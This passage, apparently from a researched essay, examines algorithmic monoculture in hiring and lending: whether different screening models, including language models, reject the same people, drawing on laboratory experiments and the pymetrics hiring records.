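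Monoculture might also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings change. When the bottom of a shared ranking changes, different people miss out. With separate rankings, the same person can miss out even when the rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B misses out again. Hedden and Raghavan add that if judgments about people are more accurate under polyculture, decisions may vary less from year to year, which would make employment more unequal over time.

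### Effort and gaming

Monoculture could also affect people's ability to improve their prospects. A rejected applicant normally hopes to learn from the experience and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a very strict monoculture would prevent this, for example if one firm forwarded its scores to another or a central platform gave each person a single permanent score. They call this a caricature, because a better algorithm would respond to things applicants can change, such as education. They also observe that some of the agency people have under polyculture is only the ability to send more applications, which favours the rich.

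The caricature is closer to practice than they suggest. According to Bommasani and colleagues, applicants couldn't retake pymetrics's games while the company was reusing their results. An applicant who had learned from a poor performance therefore couldn't show the next client any improvement, because the algorithm received only the old results.

The opposite worry is that a single algorithm encourages *gaming*, which is effort that raises a score without making the applicant any better. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2020 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming works best when there is only one measure to target, because gaming raises one score a lot while real improvement raises every score a little. But polyculture doesn't eliminate the temptation, because an applicant may gain more by gaming one firm's algorithm than by slightly raising their score with every firm.

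Hedden and Raghavan's example from college admissions shows how the same change can help some people and hurt others. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half accept only the ACT. A student with enough time and money can prepare for both and compete in two separate pools. If every college then accepts either test, a student who can prepare for only one can apply everywhere, but the student who prepared for both loses that advantage. They conclude that agency gives no general reason to prefer polyculture. That seems right for algorithms that assess people anew each time, but it doesn't answer the objection to scores that firms store and forward.

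### Loans and accounts

Most of these replies depend on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under polyculture, but they reply that this assumes polyculture creates extra jobs. That is a fair reply about hiring, although part of the hiring process does use a fixed score. Pymetrics based its recommendations on a cutoff of 0.5, so any number of applicants could pass, and scarcity began only when employers chose among them.

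Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to lending. They reason that creditors have a limited amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt, so monoculture shouldn't exclude more people from credit. This fits a small lender that has run out of funds better than it fits the US mortgage market, because many mortgage lenders sell their loans or rely on government guarantees. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a US research and policy organization, reports that the eligibility rules of these programmes often set the maximum risk that lenders accept. The Federal Housing Administration, for instance, requires a credit score of at least 580 for its standard loan with a 3.5% down payment. Under such a rule, approving one borrower doesn't take a place from another, so a rejected applicant doesn't move up when someone else withdraws.

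Suppose four lenders each have a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a particular creditworthy applicant. If their errors are independent, all four refuse only 0.16% of the time, compared with 20% if they share a score and a cutoff. But separate scores also give people who can't afford a loan four chances of approval. If each lender wrongly approves 20% of them, 59% get a loan somewhere, compared with 20% under a shared score. Some will default, which can harm the borrower as well as the lender. Lenders that foresee this have a reason to raise their cutoffs, which would remove some of the extra access. A shared score can therefore exclude more people from credit, but some of those people are better off without the loan.

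Evidence from mortgages suggests that shared cutoffs have large effects on the people below them. In a 2016 version of their research, Laufer and Paciorek documented that lenders introduced progressively higher minimum credit scores after the financial crisis. In *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (2022), they found that falling below these minimums greatly reduced people's borrowing for up to two years, and that the effect didn't reverse within four years. This doesn't show that total lending fell, since lenders could have lent the money to others.

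Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, offer evidence that the supply of loans can expand. They studied a policy that led lenders to rely more on algorithms when assessing people with low credit scores who wanted to borrow a large share of a home's price. Lending to these borrowers rose substantially while the risk of default changed little, so the earlier rules had apparently kept out many people who could repay. The result also counts against blaming algorithms in general for exclusion, although White and higher-income borrowers gained the most.

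Bank accounts are even less scarce than loans, since a bank can usually open another one at little cost. Yet according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, banks usually request a report from a screening company before opening an account. These companies collect negative information from other banks. Bankrate, a personal finance site, lists suspected fraud among the common reasons for a bad report, along with unpaid overdrafts and sharing an account with someone who had these problems. If every bank refuses people reported for suspected fraud, this doesn't free up accounts for others, because the number of accounts isn't fixed. The same is true of a marketplace or delivery platform that can admit any number of users.

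### Judgments that last or move between domains

Hedden and Raghavan answered the worry about repeated exclusion by saying that good algorithms revise their rankings. A stored judgment weakens that reply, even where places are scarce. Suppose, in their three-candidate example, that jobs last a year and everyone then reapplies. If the firms share a new random ranking each year, C misses out three years running with probability 1/27, or about 4%. If they store the first ranking and reuse it, the probability is 1/3. One person is out of work each year in both cases, but with the stored ranking it is always the same person. The same person would also miss out every year if each firm stored its own separate ranking and the firms always hired in the same order. The repeated exclusion therefore comes from storing the rankings, which fits the view of Jain and colleagues that a monoculture is tolerable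 when the people it excludes keep changing.

If C really is the weakest candidate every year, repeated rejection may be justified. But no one can tell from a stored ranking whether C is still the weakest, has since improved, or was unlucky the first time.

A judgment made in one part of life can also affect another. Employers have used credit scores to judge applicants, reasoning that the scores correlate with job performance. Jain and colleagues describe how bottlenecks chain together when one decision becomes an input to the next. Creel and Hellman consider an algorithm that affects several domains more worrying than one that affects only hiring or lending.

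The argument from fixed numbers doesn't settle this case. Suppose the markets for jobs, loans and rented homes each exclude 10% of people. If the three exclusions are independent, 27% of people miss out on at least one, but only 0.1% miss out on all three. If one score decides everything, each market still excludes 10%, but they are the same people, so 10% miss out on all three and nobody else misses out on any. Which is worse depends on whether losing all three does more than three times the harm of losing one. It plausibly does, because someone with a job but no loan can save, while someone with neither may struggle to pay rent.

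Rejection in one domain can also worsen the evidence about a person in another. Laufer and Paciorek found that access to a new mortgage made people less likely to fall behind on their other debts. People whom lenders refuse may therefore miss more payments, which lowers their credit scores. An employer that checks those scores would then see worse records partly because lenders had refused these people.

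## Laboratory tests of whether different models reject the same people

The objections to monoculture depend partly on whether decision-makers with different models still turn away the same people. Employers rarely disclose which model they use or whom it rejected, but in a laboratory, researchers can give many models the same cases and compare the results person by person.

### A measure of shared failure

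The multiples in the example of ten employers follow a measure from *Picking on the Same Person*. In that paper, Bommasani and colleagues define a *systemic failure* as a case in which every model fails the same person, and they divide the observed rate of such cases by the independence baseline:

homogenization = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (product of the models' separate failure rates)

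A failure can be a rejection or, where the right answer is known, a mistake.

In one of their examples, two models judge four people, and each model is wrong about two of them. If both are wrong about the same two, the systemic failure rate is 50% against an expected 25%, so the measure is 2. If they are wrong about different people, nobody is misjudged by both models and the measure is 0. As with the ten employers, testing each model separately can't reveal the difference, and comparing groups may not either. If the four people belong to two racial groups and each model is wrong about one member of each, the groups' error rates are the same whether or not the models are wrong about the same people.

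The highest possible score depends on how often the models fail. Two models that always fail the same 40% of people score 2.5, while two that always fail the same 5% score 20. Models can therefore score higher while harming fewer people.

### Shared training data and shared foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues hypothesized that models built from the same components fail the same people more often. They first tested this component-sharing hypothesis with training data as the shared component, using records of 1,000 German loans and US census survey data on 3.6 million people. In each experiment, they trained several models to predict different things about the same people. With the census data, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted their income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether they had health insurance. Any wrong prediction counted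 as a failure, even one in the person's favor.

The experiment compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from their own sample of the same size, drawn from the same dataset. The models that shared a sample generally had more systemic failures, although individual error rates were almost identical in the two groups. This is probably because models that share a small sample learn the same accidental patterns, as in Creel and Hellman's example of the Williams graduates.

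Separate samples did not always reduce shared failures and sometimes increased them. The gap also closed as the samples grew, because large samples from the same population are similar. An employer that collects its own data from the same population as everyone else may therefore gain little independence. In the census experiments, the measure stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals, so comparing groups would have missed most of the effect.

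The results for foundation models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models learned only from these photographs. Others started from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a much larger collection of images from the web. For these, the researchers either adjusted all of CLIP's weights (*fine-tuning*) or left them fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output (*probing*). If sharing a foundation model leads to shared failures, probing should produce the most, because it keeps the whole foundation model, and the models without CLIP should have the fewest. Probing did produce more shared failures than fine-tuning, but the models without CLIP had the most.

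Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models without CLIP all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so. If so, the comparison changed both whether the models shared a foundation model and how much varied data they drew on. The training-data experiment is easier to interpret because it changed only whether the training samples were the same.

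Their experiments with a language model, RoBERTa, fitted the hypothesis somewhat better. Probing again produced the most homogeneous results. But a method that leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights does not reliably predict homogenization. These tests also used four unrelated collections of text, with no individuals in common, and could compare results only by gender.

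### Mistakes that language models share

Screening tools increasingly use large language models, which differ greatly from the small models in the loan and census experiments. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of large language models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

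Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

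Models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these features. According to the regression for Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, yet these two gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so using both would have added almost no diversity.

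Later evidence points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge whether answers are correct. Among ten such judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. That sounds low, but it greatly reduces the value of a panel. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

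*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes about people, but a second model may be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

For résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, and it made little difference whether the same company had made both models. This figure probably overstates the agreement between models, because any error in the human rating becomes part of both models' measured errors. If two models and the human rater all made independent errors of the same typical size, this method would still give a correlation of 0.5.

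### Hard questions and weak applicants

Even on questions with a known answer, models may get the same ones wrong because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data (Garg also worked on the original study). They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement these estimates left unexplained. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation became slightly negative.

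But the adjustment can also hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared uncorrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to expect. They couldn't determine whether the Helm models form a monoculture. On the other leaderboard, models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some monoculture.

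The same problem arises with people, with weak applications in place of hard questions. For example, ten employers might share nothing and decide independently, each rejecting 10% of strong applicants and 70% of weak ones. If half of all applicants are weak, each employer rejects 40% overall, and 1.4% of applicants are rejected by all ten. That is about 135 times the independence baseline of 0.01%, and close to the 1.6% in the earlier illustration, where employers copied the first verdict half the time. A high score on the homogenization measure can therefore come from copying, a shared model or simply differences between applicants.

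Adjusting for weak applications could hide an injustice, just as adjusting for difficulty hid the similarity of OpenAI's models. If every model wrongly marked people down for a gap in their work history, those people would look like weak applicants, and the adjustment would remove the shared mistake from the results.

One solution is to build cases in which the better candidate is known. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used language models to help write résumés for 186 real job descriptions. They made better or worse versions by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications, then asked nine models to pick the better candidate, with the option of declining to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 96% of the time on average. When a model failed, it usually declined to choose. The typical model picked the worse candidate in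 only 7% of its failures.

Mistakes that more than half of the models shared were fairly uncommon, at 13% when the résumés differed in educational credentials and 12% when they differed in soft skills such as passion or curiosity. But these résumés were easier to judge than real ones. The models' accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the test started from anonymized real résumés.

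Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in signs of race and gender. The right response was not to choose, but most models chose someone in more than 10% of these pairs. This resembles Creel and Hellman's case of Alice and Juan, because a shared way of breaking ties would keep excluding the same people without helping any employer. When the models had to choose, they tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

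### Simulated hiring markets

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate how these correlations would affect applicants. In the first simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of 60 applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used one model, they would interview the same 15 people, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

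The simulations covered five arrangements: one model for every firm, models from one company, the latest model from each of several companies, models picked at random, and applicants chosen at random. Systemic exclusion fell from the first arrangement to the last. Using models from one company, or only the latest models, led to somewhat more exclusion than picking models at random, but this difference was small compared with the increase when every firm shared one model.

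Perhaps few of the 20% who got no interviews had good reason to complain. Kim and colleagues took 20 résumés from each of three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), so 40 of the 60 applicants for each job came from another field. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because it gives interviews to unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if the résumés are a poor fit.

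A second simulation had 30 firms that each hired one of the 60 applicants, so half went without a job under every arrangement. The results largely matched the predictions of Peng and Garg, who also worked on this study. Among the arrangements with language models, the applicants whom human raters scored highest were least likely to get jobs when the firms shared a model. They were most likely to get jobs when the firms used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly picked models. For the firms, the gain in accuracy therefore outweighed the loss of diversity.

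Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all firms shared a model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. With the number of jobs fixed, a shared model was therefore best for applicants by these two measures, even though it led to the most exclusion at the interview stage.

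### What post-training changes

Bias could make shared rejections fall more heavily on some groups. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, investigated this by testing two versions of each of ten open models from ten developers. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, while a *post-trained* model has had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers. Employers would normally use post-trained models.

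Bone and colleagues created 760 pairs of job seekers across 76 occupations, using statistics from online vacancies and career profiles. Each model received a vacancy and two short profiles and chose one person to interview. One profile in each pair appeared in eight versions, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman and graduation dates that implied an age under 35 or over 45. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the two profiles in reverse order in half the trials. The *callback rate* is the share of trials in which the model chose the profile that varied.

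The researchers count a person as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models have a callback rate below 50%. The share of people excluded rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with post-trained ones. Since one profile in each pair has to lose, ten identical models with firm preferences would exclude about half of the profiles. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, they would exclude about 1%.

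Part of the increase may come from how the test treats indecision. A model that always chose the first profile would give every profile a callback rate of exactly 50%, because the order was reversed half the time, so it would never count as rejecting anyone. If post-training makes models more decisive, measured exclusion can rise even when their underlying preferences are no more alike.

To find out why the models agreed, Bone and colleagues split the agreement into two parts:

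- *Bias correlation* measures whether models react alike to race, gender and age. For each pair of profiles, the researchers compared the callback rate for each version with the rate for the young White man, then correlated these differences between models.
- *Residual correlation* measures whether models agree for other reasons. The researchers averaged the callback rate over all eight versions, which cancels out the changes in name and age, then correlated these averages between models.

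After post-training, the average residual correlation between two models rose by 0.38, while the average bias correlation rose by only 0.09. Bone and colleagues conclude that exclusion increased overall mainly because the models got better at recognizing suitable candidates. As evidence, they report that the match between candidates and the vacancy on job titles, degrees and skills explained 16.5% of the variation in callback rates for post-trained models, up from 9.3% for base models.

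That still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so residual correlation isn't a pure measure of merit. It would increase if the models shared a preference for certain universities, or reacted the same way to the age of the competing candidate, whose profile stayed the same in all eight comparisons.

The differences in exclusion between groups were mostly by age. Among post-trained models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight groups, averaging 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones. Among base models, it ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%. The gap between the most and least excluded groups was about 5 percentage points in base models and 10 in post-trained models. The ratio between their rates fell from nearly three to less than two, because exclusion rose for every group.

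Post-training reduced callbacks for older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Post-training also shifted callbacks slightly towards Black and female applicants, but a few unusual models accounted for much of this.

Bone and colleagues looked for where the age effect begins by testing Olmo, a model whose developer, the research institute AllenAI, publishes versions from several stages of training. The base model's callback rate was 5 percentage points lower for older applicants than for younger ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the gap was 10 points. It hardly changed in the two later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the influence of qualifications, so the same stage made the model better at the task and more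 biased by age. The researchers treat this as a lead for further work, since it comes from a single model.

The results also depend on how the models are asked to judge applicants. In a second experiment, the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training again increased exclusion and made it more unequal by age, but the exclusion rates were very different from those in the first experiment. They were below 1% for every group with base models and between 47% and 55% with post-trained models. The direction of the change therefore seems more reliable than the 17.3% figure.

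### From ten models to ten employers

A person whom ten models reject in an experiment might still get an interview from one of ten employers. In Bone and colleagues' main experiment, someone whom every model calls back 45% of the time counts as systemically excluded. If ten employers each used a different one of these models and ran it once, at least one would choose them 99.7% of the time. Real applicants also compete against many people instead of one, and as Hedden and Raghavan point out, the remaining candidates differ from firm to firm once hiring begins.

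Employers can also set different pass marks, which makes agreement harder to see. The 39% disagreement among the three models in *AutoScreen-FW* therefore doesn't rule out monoculture. Three models could rank everyone in the same order and still disagree this often if they rejected the bottom 30%, 50% and 69%. All three would then reject the same 30% of applicants, almost three times the roughly 10% expected if their decisions were independent. Differences in strictness probably explain some of the disagreement in *AutoScreen-FW*, where GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than the other models for content, structure and language.

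Employers can also word their instructions differently. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt compared the fear that all models will decide alike with the opposite fear, that equally accurate models will give arbitrary and conflicting results. Their results for 50 language models fell between the two. The models were similar, but changing the prompt produced some diversity. Bone and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so they may have found more agreement than there would be among employers who write their own.

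Other features of these experiments could make them understate the problem. Bone and colleagues gave ten developers' models equal weight, but if most employers bought from one or two vendors, their decisions would be closer to those of a single shared model. All ten models were small enough to run on one graphics processor. If the link between accuracy and shared errors holds, the larger models that commercial vendors can use may agree more.

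None of these experiments used real applicants. Bone and colleagues generated their profiles from statistics, and Kim and colleagues combined résumés from public collections with old advertisements from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Neither team had several recruiters judge the same applications, so we can't tell from their results whether language models agree more than people would. Records of real applicants, such as the pymetrics data in the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, can help with this.

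The models in these tests had no memory of the people they judged and no access to one another's judgments, so their agreement came only from the models themselves and the applications.

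## Records from screening systems in use

Two studies by overlapping teams have looked for shared failures in records of commercial systems, and the second of them covers real job applications.

### Commercial systems and dermatologists

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares commercial systems that recognize spoken commands, read emotions in faces, or judge whether a text is positive or negative. It covers three competing systems for each task, sold by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. On all eleven datasets, the three systems made mistakes on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one speech dataset, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If those errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings,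 but they all failed on 12.9%.

Improvements in individual systems did little to reduce these shared failures. When a system improved from one year to the next, items that both competitors had also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier mistakes but only 10% of the mistakes it corrected.

Toups and colleagues also compared two medical models with two dermatologists. All four had classified 656 images of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and biopsies had established the correct diagnoses. Both pairs agreed more often than chance predicts, the dermatologists more so than the models. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance predicts on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Relying on these dermatologists instead of the models would still have produced shared mistakes,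 but it would have changed which patients they affected.

Hard cases explain part of this. On images that both dermatologists classified correctly, the models' mistakes coincided about as often as independent mistakes would. The additional shared mistakes were on images that the dermatologists also got wrong.

### One set of game results for many employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani and colleagues, uses records from pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the average position drew 2,404 applications. Pymetrics shared the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it couldn't veto their findings.

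Pymetrics screens job applicants by their results in games, not by their résumés. Employers send applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job there and trains the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Each model is a single-purpose classifier, not a language model, and always gives the same score to the same game results.

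Twelve of pymetrics' games are the same for every position, so it could reuse a person's results when they applied to another employer within 330 days. Its database was therefore a shared record in everyday use years before recruiting agents had a memory. The database stored measurements of how people played rather than judgments about them, and each employer's own model was used to judge applicants from those measurements.

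Some employers shared a model as well as the stored results. Of the 555 models in the records, 42 served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. Bommasani and colleagues identified shared models by their ID numbers, so they may have missed some. But very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so these cases can't explain much of the overall pattern.

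### People whom every model rejected

Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" result as a rejection. The records don't include final hiring decisions, and clients used the recommendations in different ways, with some preferring a scale with several grades. But each position drew thousands of applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to consider someone pymetrics had not recommended.

Most people in the records applied only once. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of the 522 who applied to exactly ten. That 4% represents only about 21 people, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 2.6% to 6%. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people.

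The researchers compute the independence baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaging the results over all applicants. Suppose one person applies to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, and another applies to three that reject 60%, 70% and 80%. Under independence, their chances of being rejected everywhere are 6% and 33.6%, so the baseline for the pair is 19.8%. This method accounts for some people applying to more selective positions, but not for differences between the people themselves.

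If each position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The exact baseline depends on which positions people chose, but for every number of applications, the observed share of people rejected from all their positions was higher than that baseline by far more than chance could explain.

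The observed rate of rejection from every position also fell slowly, from 10% among people who applied to four positions to 4% among those who applied to ten. If the two groups were similar, this drop would mean that someone rejected from every position so far had about an 86% chance of rejection from the next one, twice the average rejection rate.

### Similar models or unsuitable applicants

As in the earlier example of strong and weak applicants, differences between people could produce this excess even if the employers shared nothing. Suppose that 15% of applicants suit few of the available jobs and have an 88% chance of rejection at each one, while everyone else has a 34% chance. For any given person, the decisions are independent. The average rejection rate is then 42%, and the share of people who fail everywhere is

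- four positions: (0.15 × 0.88⁴) + (0.85 × 0.34⁴) ≈ 10%
- ten positions: (0.15 × 0.88¹⁰) + (0.85 × 0.34¹⁰) ≈ 4%

These invented chances reproduce the study's main figures from differences between people alone. But the arithmetic would be the same if the unlucky 15% were good workers who played the games on a bad day, or whose style of play happened to score low with most of the models.

The way people search for jobs could add to the excess. People who find work stop applying and the rest continue, so those with many applications are disproportionately people who have been unsuccessful. In an extreme case, everyone stops at their first recommendation or after four applications. Anyone with four applications has then failed the first three, and 42% of this group fail all four, compared with a baseline of 3%. The real effect is probably much weaker, because a recommendation isn't a job and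 most people who get one would keep looking.

People also tend to apply for similar jobs. Someone who wants to be a financial analyst may apply to four banks and be screened by four models, each trained on people who do much the same work. The baseline accounts for how selective the four positions are, but not for how similar they are. The published rates also count positions rather than employers, so some people may have been screened by the same model several times at one company. This was probably uncommon, because in a random sample of applicants, the average person was screened by 1.23 different models, almost the same as the 1.24 applications per person in the full records.

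### A simulation with every model

Since the models are deterministic, pymetrics could run them on people who had never applied for those jobs. Bommasani and colleagues chose 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 from 495 models. Nobody failed with every model, and the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%.

That result is only partly reassuring, because nobody applies for every job in every country. The researchers therefore constructed a more realistic set of screening models for each person. It included the models that had assessed that person, plus any model that had assessed someone else screened by one of those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's set and checked whether all of them rejected that person.

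With the models' actual decisions, it took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. For example, if ten independent models each reject half of all applicants, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or just under 0.1%.

The figure of 25 is an average, and people with the fewest recommendations are still more likely than others to be rejected by every model. Ten models drawn at random from the full 495 would all reject the person with 52 recommendations about a third of the time, and 25 models would do so about 6% of the time. The figure also depends on very few people, because 0.1% of 939 is about one person.

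The simulation makes some of the innocent explanations for the excess less likely. The researchers fixed the number of applications, so the excess can't be due to unsuccessful people applying more often. They also drew different models each time, so it can't be due to people being assessed by one model repeatedly. Applicants' preference for similar jobs should also matter less, although the constructed ranges still partly reflect it. The remaining explanations are similarity between the models, the reuse of one set of game results, and real differences in how many jobs people suit.

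The models are likely to be similar because each one learned to distinguish a client's employees from random people in the same database, using mostly the same games. If employees of large companies generally play differently from the people in that database, every model could learn to reward the same style of play. This would be a case of the component-sharing hypothesis, since the models share both the measurements and half of the training examples.

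The effect of the stored results depends on how much a person's play varies from day to day. If it varies a lot, one bad session becomes an error that every model shares for 330 days. Researchers could estimate this variation from people who applied again after their results expired and played a second time. If those people's outcomes agreed much less across the two sessions than within a single session, the stored results would account for much of the excess.

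Real differences in fit are the hardest explanation to assess. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well anyone would do a job, and they didn't test whether the models pick good employees. Earlier critics, whom they cite, have questioned whether play in such games can predict success at work. If it can't, the repeated rejections are close to Creel and Hellman's case of an arbitrary rule applied across a sector, but if it can, many of the people who failed everywhere may have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. The study shows that the same people were turned down repeatedly, but not which of these explanations is right.

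### The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for the excess where no single vendor did the screening. They used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

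The experiment rarely sent the same résumé to two employers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other traits, such as membership of a political club. Of the 318 "people" with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, differences from the baseline were no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may therefore be specific to centralized algorithmic screening rather than a general feature of hiring.

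The comparison is weak evidence because the fictitious applicants barely differed in ways that mattered to employers. The experiment tested for discrimination, so its designers made the résumés about equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing, and those traits had small effects. According to Kline and colleagues, a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that helped fund the experiment, reports no significant differences by education or politics.

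Such applicants could reveal little agreement among employers. Suppose employers contact 23% of applicants with Black names and 25% of those with White names, and each group makes up half of the applicants. Ten employers who shared this bias but otherwise decided independently would all ignore about 6.5% of applicants, compared with a baseline of about 6.4% without the bias. That difference would be almost impossible to detect. Employers might agree strongly about real candidates, some of whom are much better qualified than others, and still look independent in this experiment.

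The two sets of records also differ in other ways. The fictitious applicants sought only entry-level work in the United States, whereas pymetrics screened people in many countries for jobs up to director level. Some of the 108 companies probably used their own screening algorithms.

The dermatologists may be a better guide to what human recruiters would do, even though their task was different. They judged real lesions, some much harder than others, and their mistakes coincided more than the models' did. A fairer test would have several recruiters and several pymetrics models assess the same real applicants, then compare how far each group exceeds its own baseline.

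The pymetrics results are also hard to apply to language models. Pymetrics's applicants had to keep the same results for most of a year, while an applicant screened by a language model can rewrite a résumé before the next application, and many language models give varying scores even to an unchanged résumé. These differences would make systemic rejection less common with language models. But pymetrics trained hundreds of separate models on different companies' employees. Employers that all screen with one general-purpose model have less variety than that, unless their instructions differ a great deal.

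### Racial differences by position

The study also examined whether the models disadvantaged particular racial groups. US regulators use the *four-fifths rule*, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation for *adverse impact* if the difference is statistically significant. Adverse impact isn't automatically illegal, because an employer may be able to justify the selection method.

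Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact at some of them. Employers hire for one position at a time, and US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. When the researchers pooled all positions, they found no ratio below 0.8, as researchers at pymetrics had previously. Models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones in the pooled data, a ratio of 0.90.

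| Applicants' race | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Members who applied to at least one such position | Group's applications that went to such positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 30.7% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

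Pooling can hide such gaps. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 70% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants for a warehouse job, but 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants for a finance job. If each group applies in equal numbers to both jobs, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups. In the pymetrics records, however, adverse impact on White applicants was rare, so pooling probably hid the large gaps more by averaging them with many small ones than by cancelling them out.

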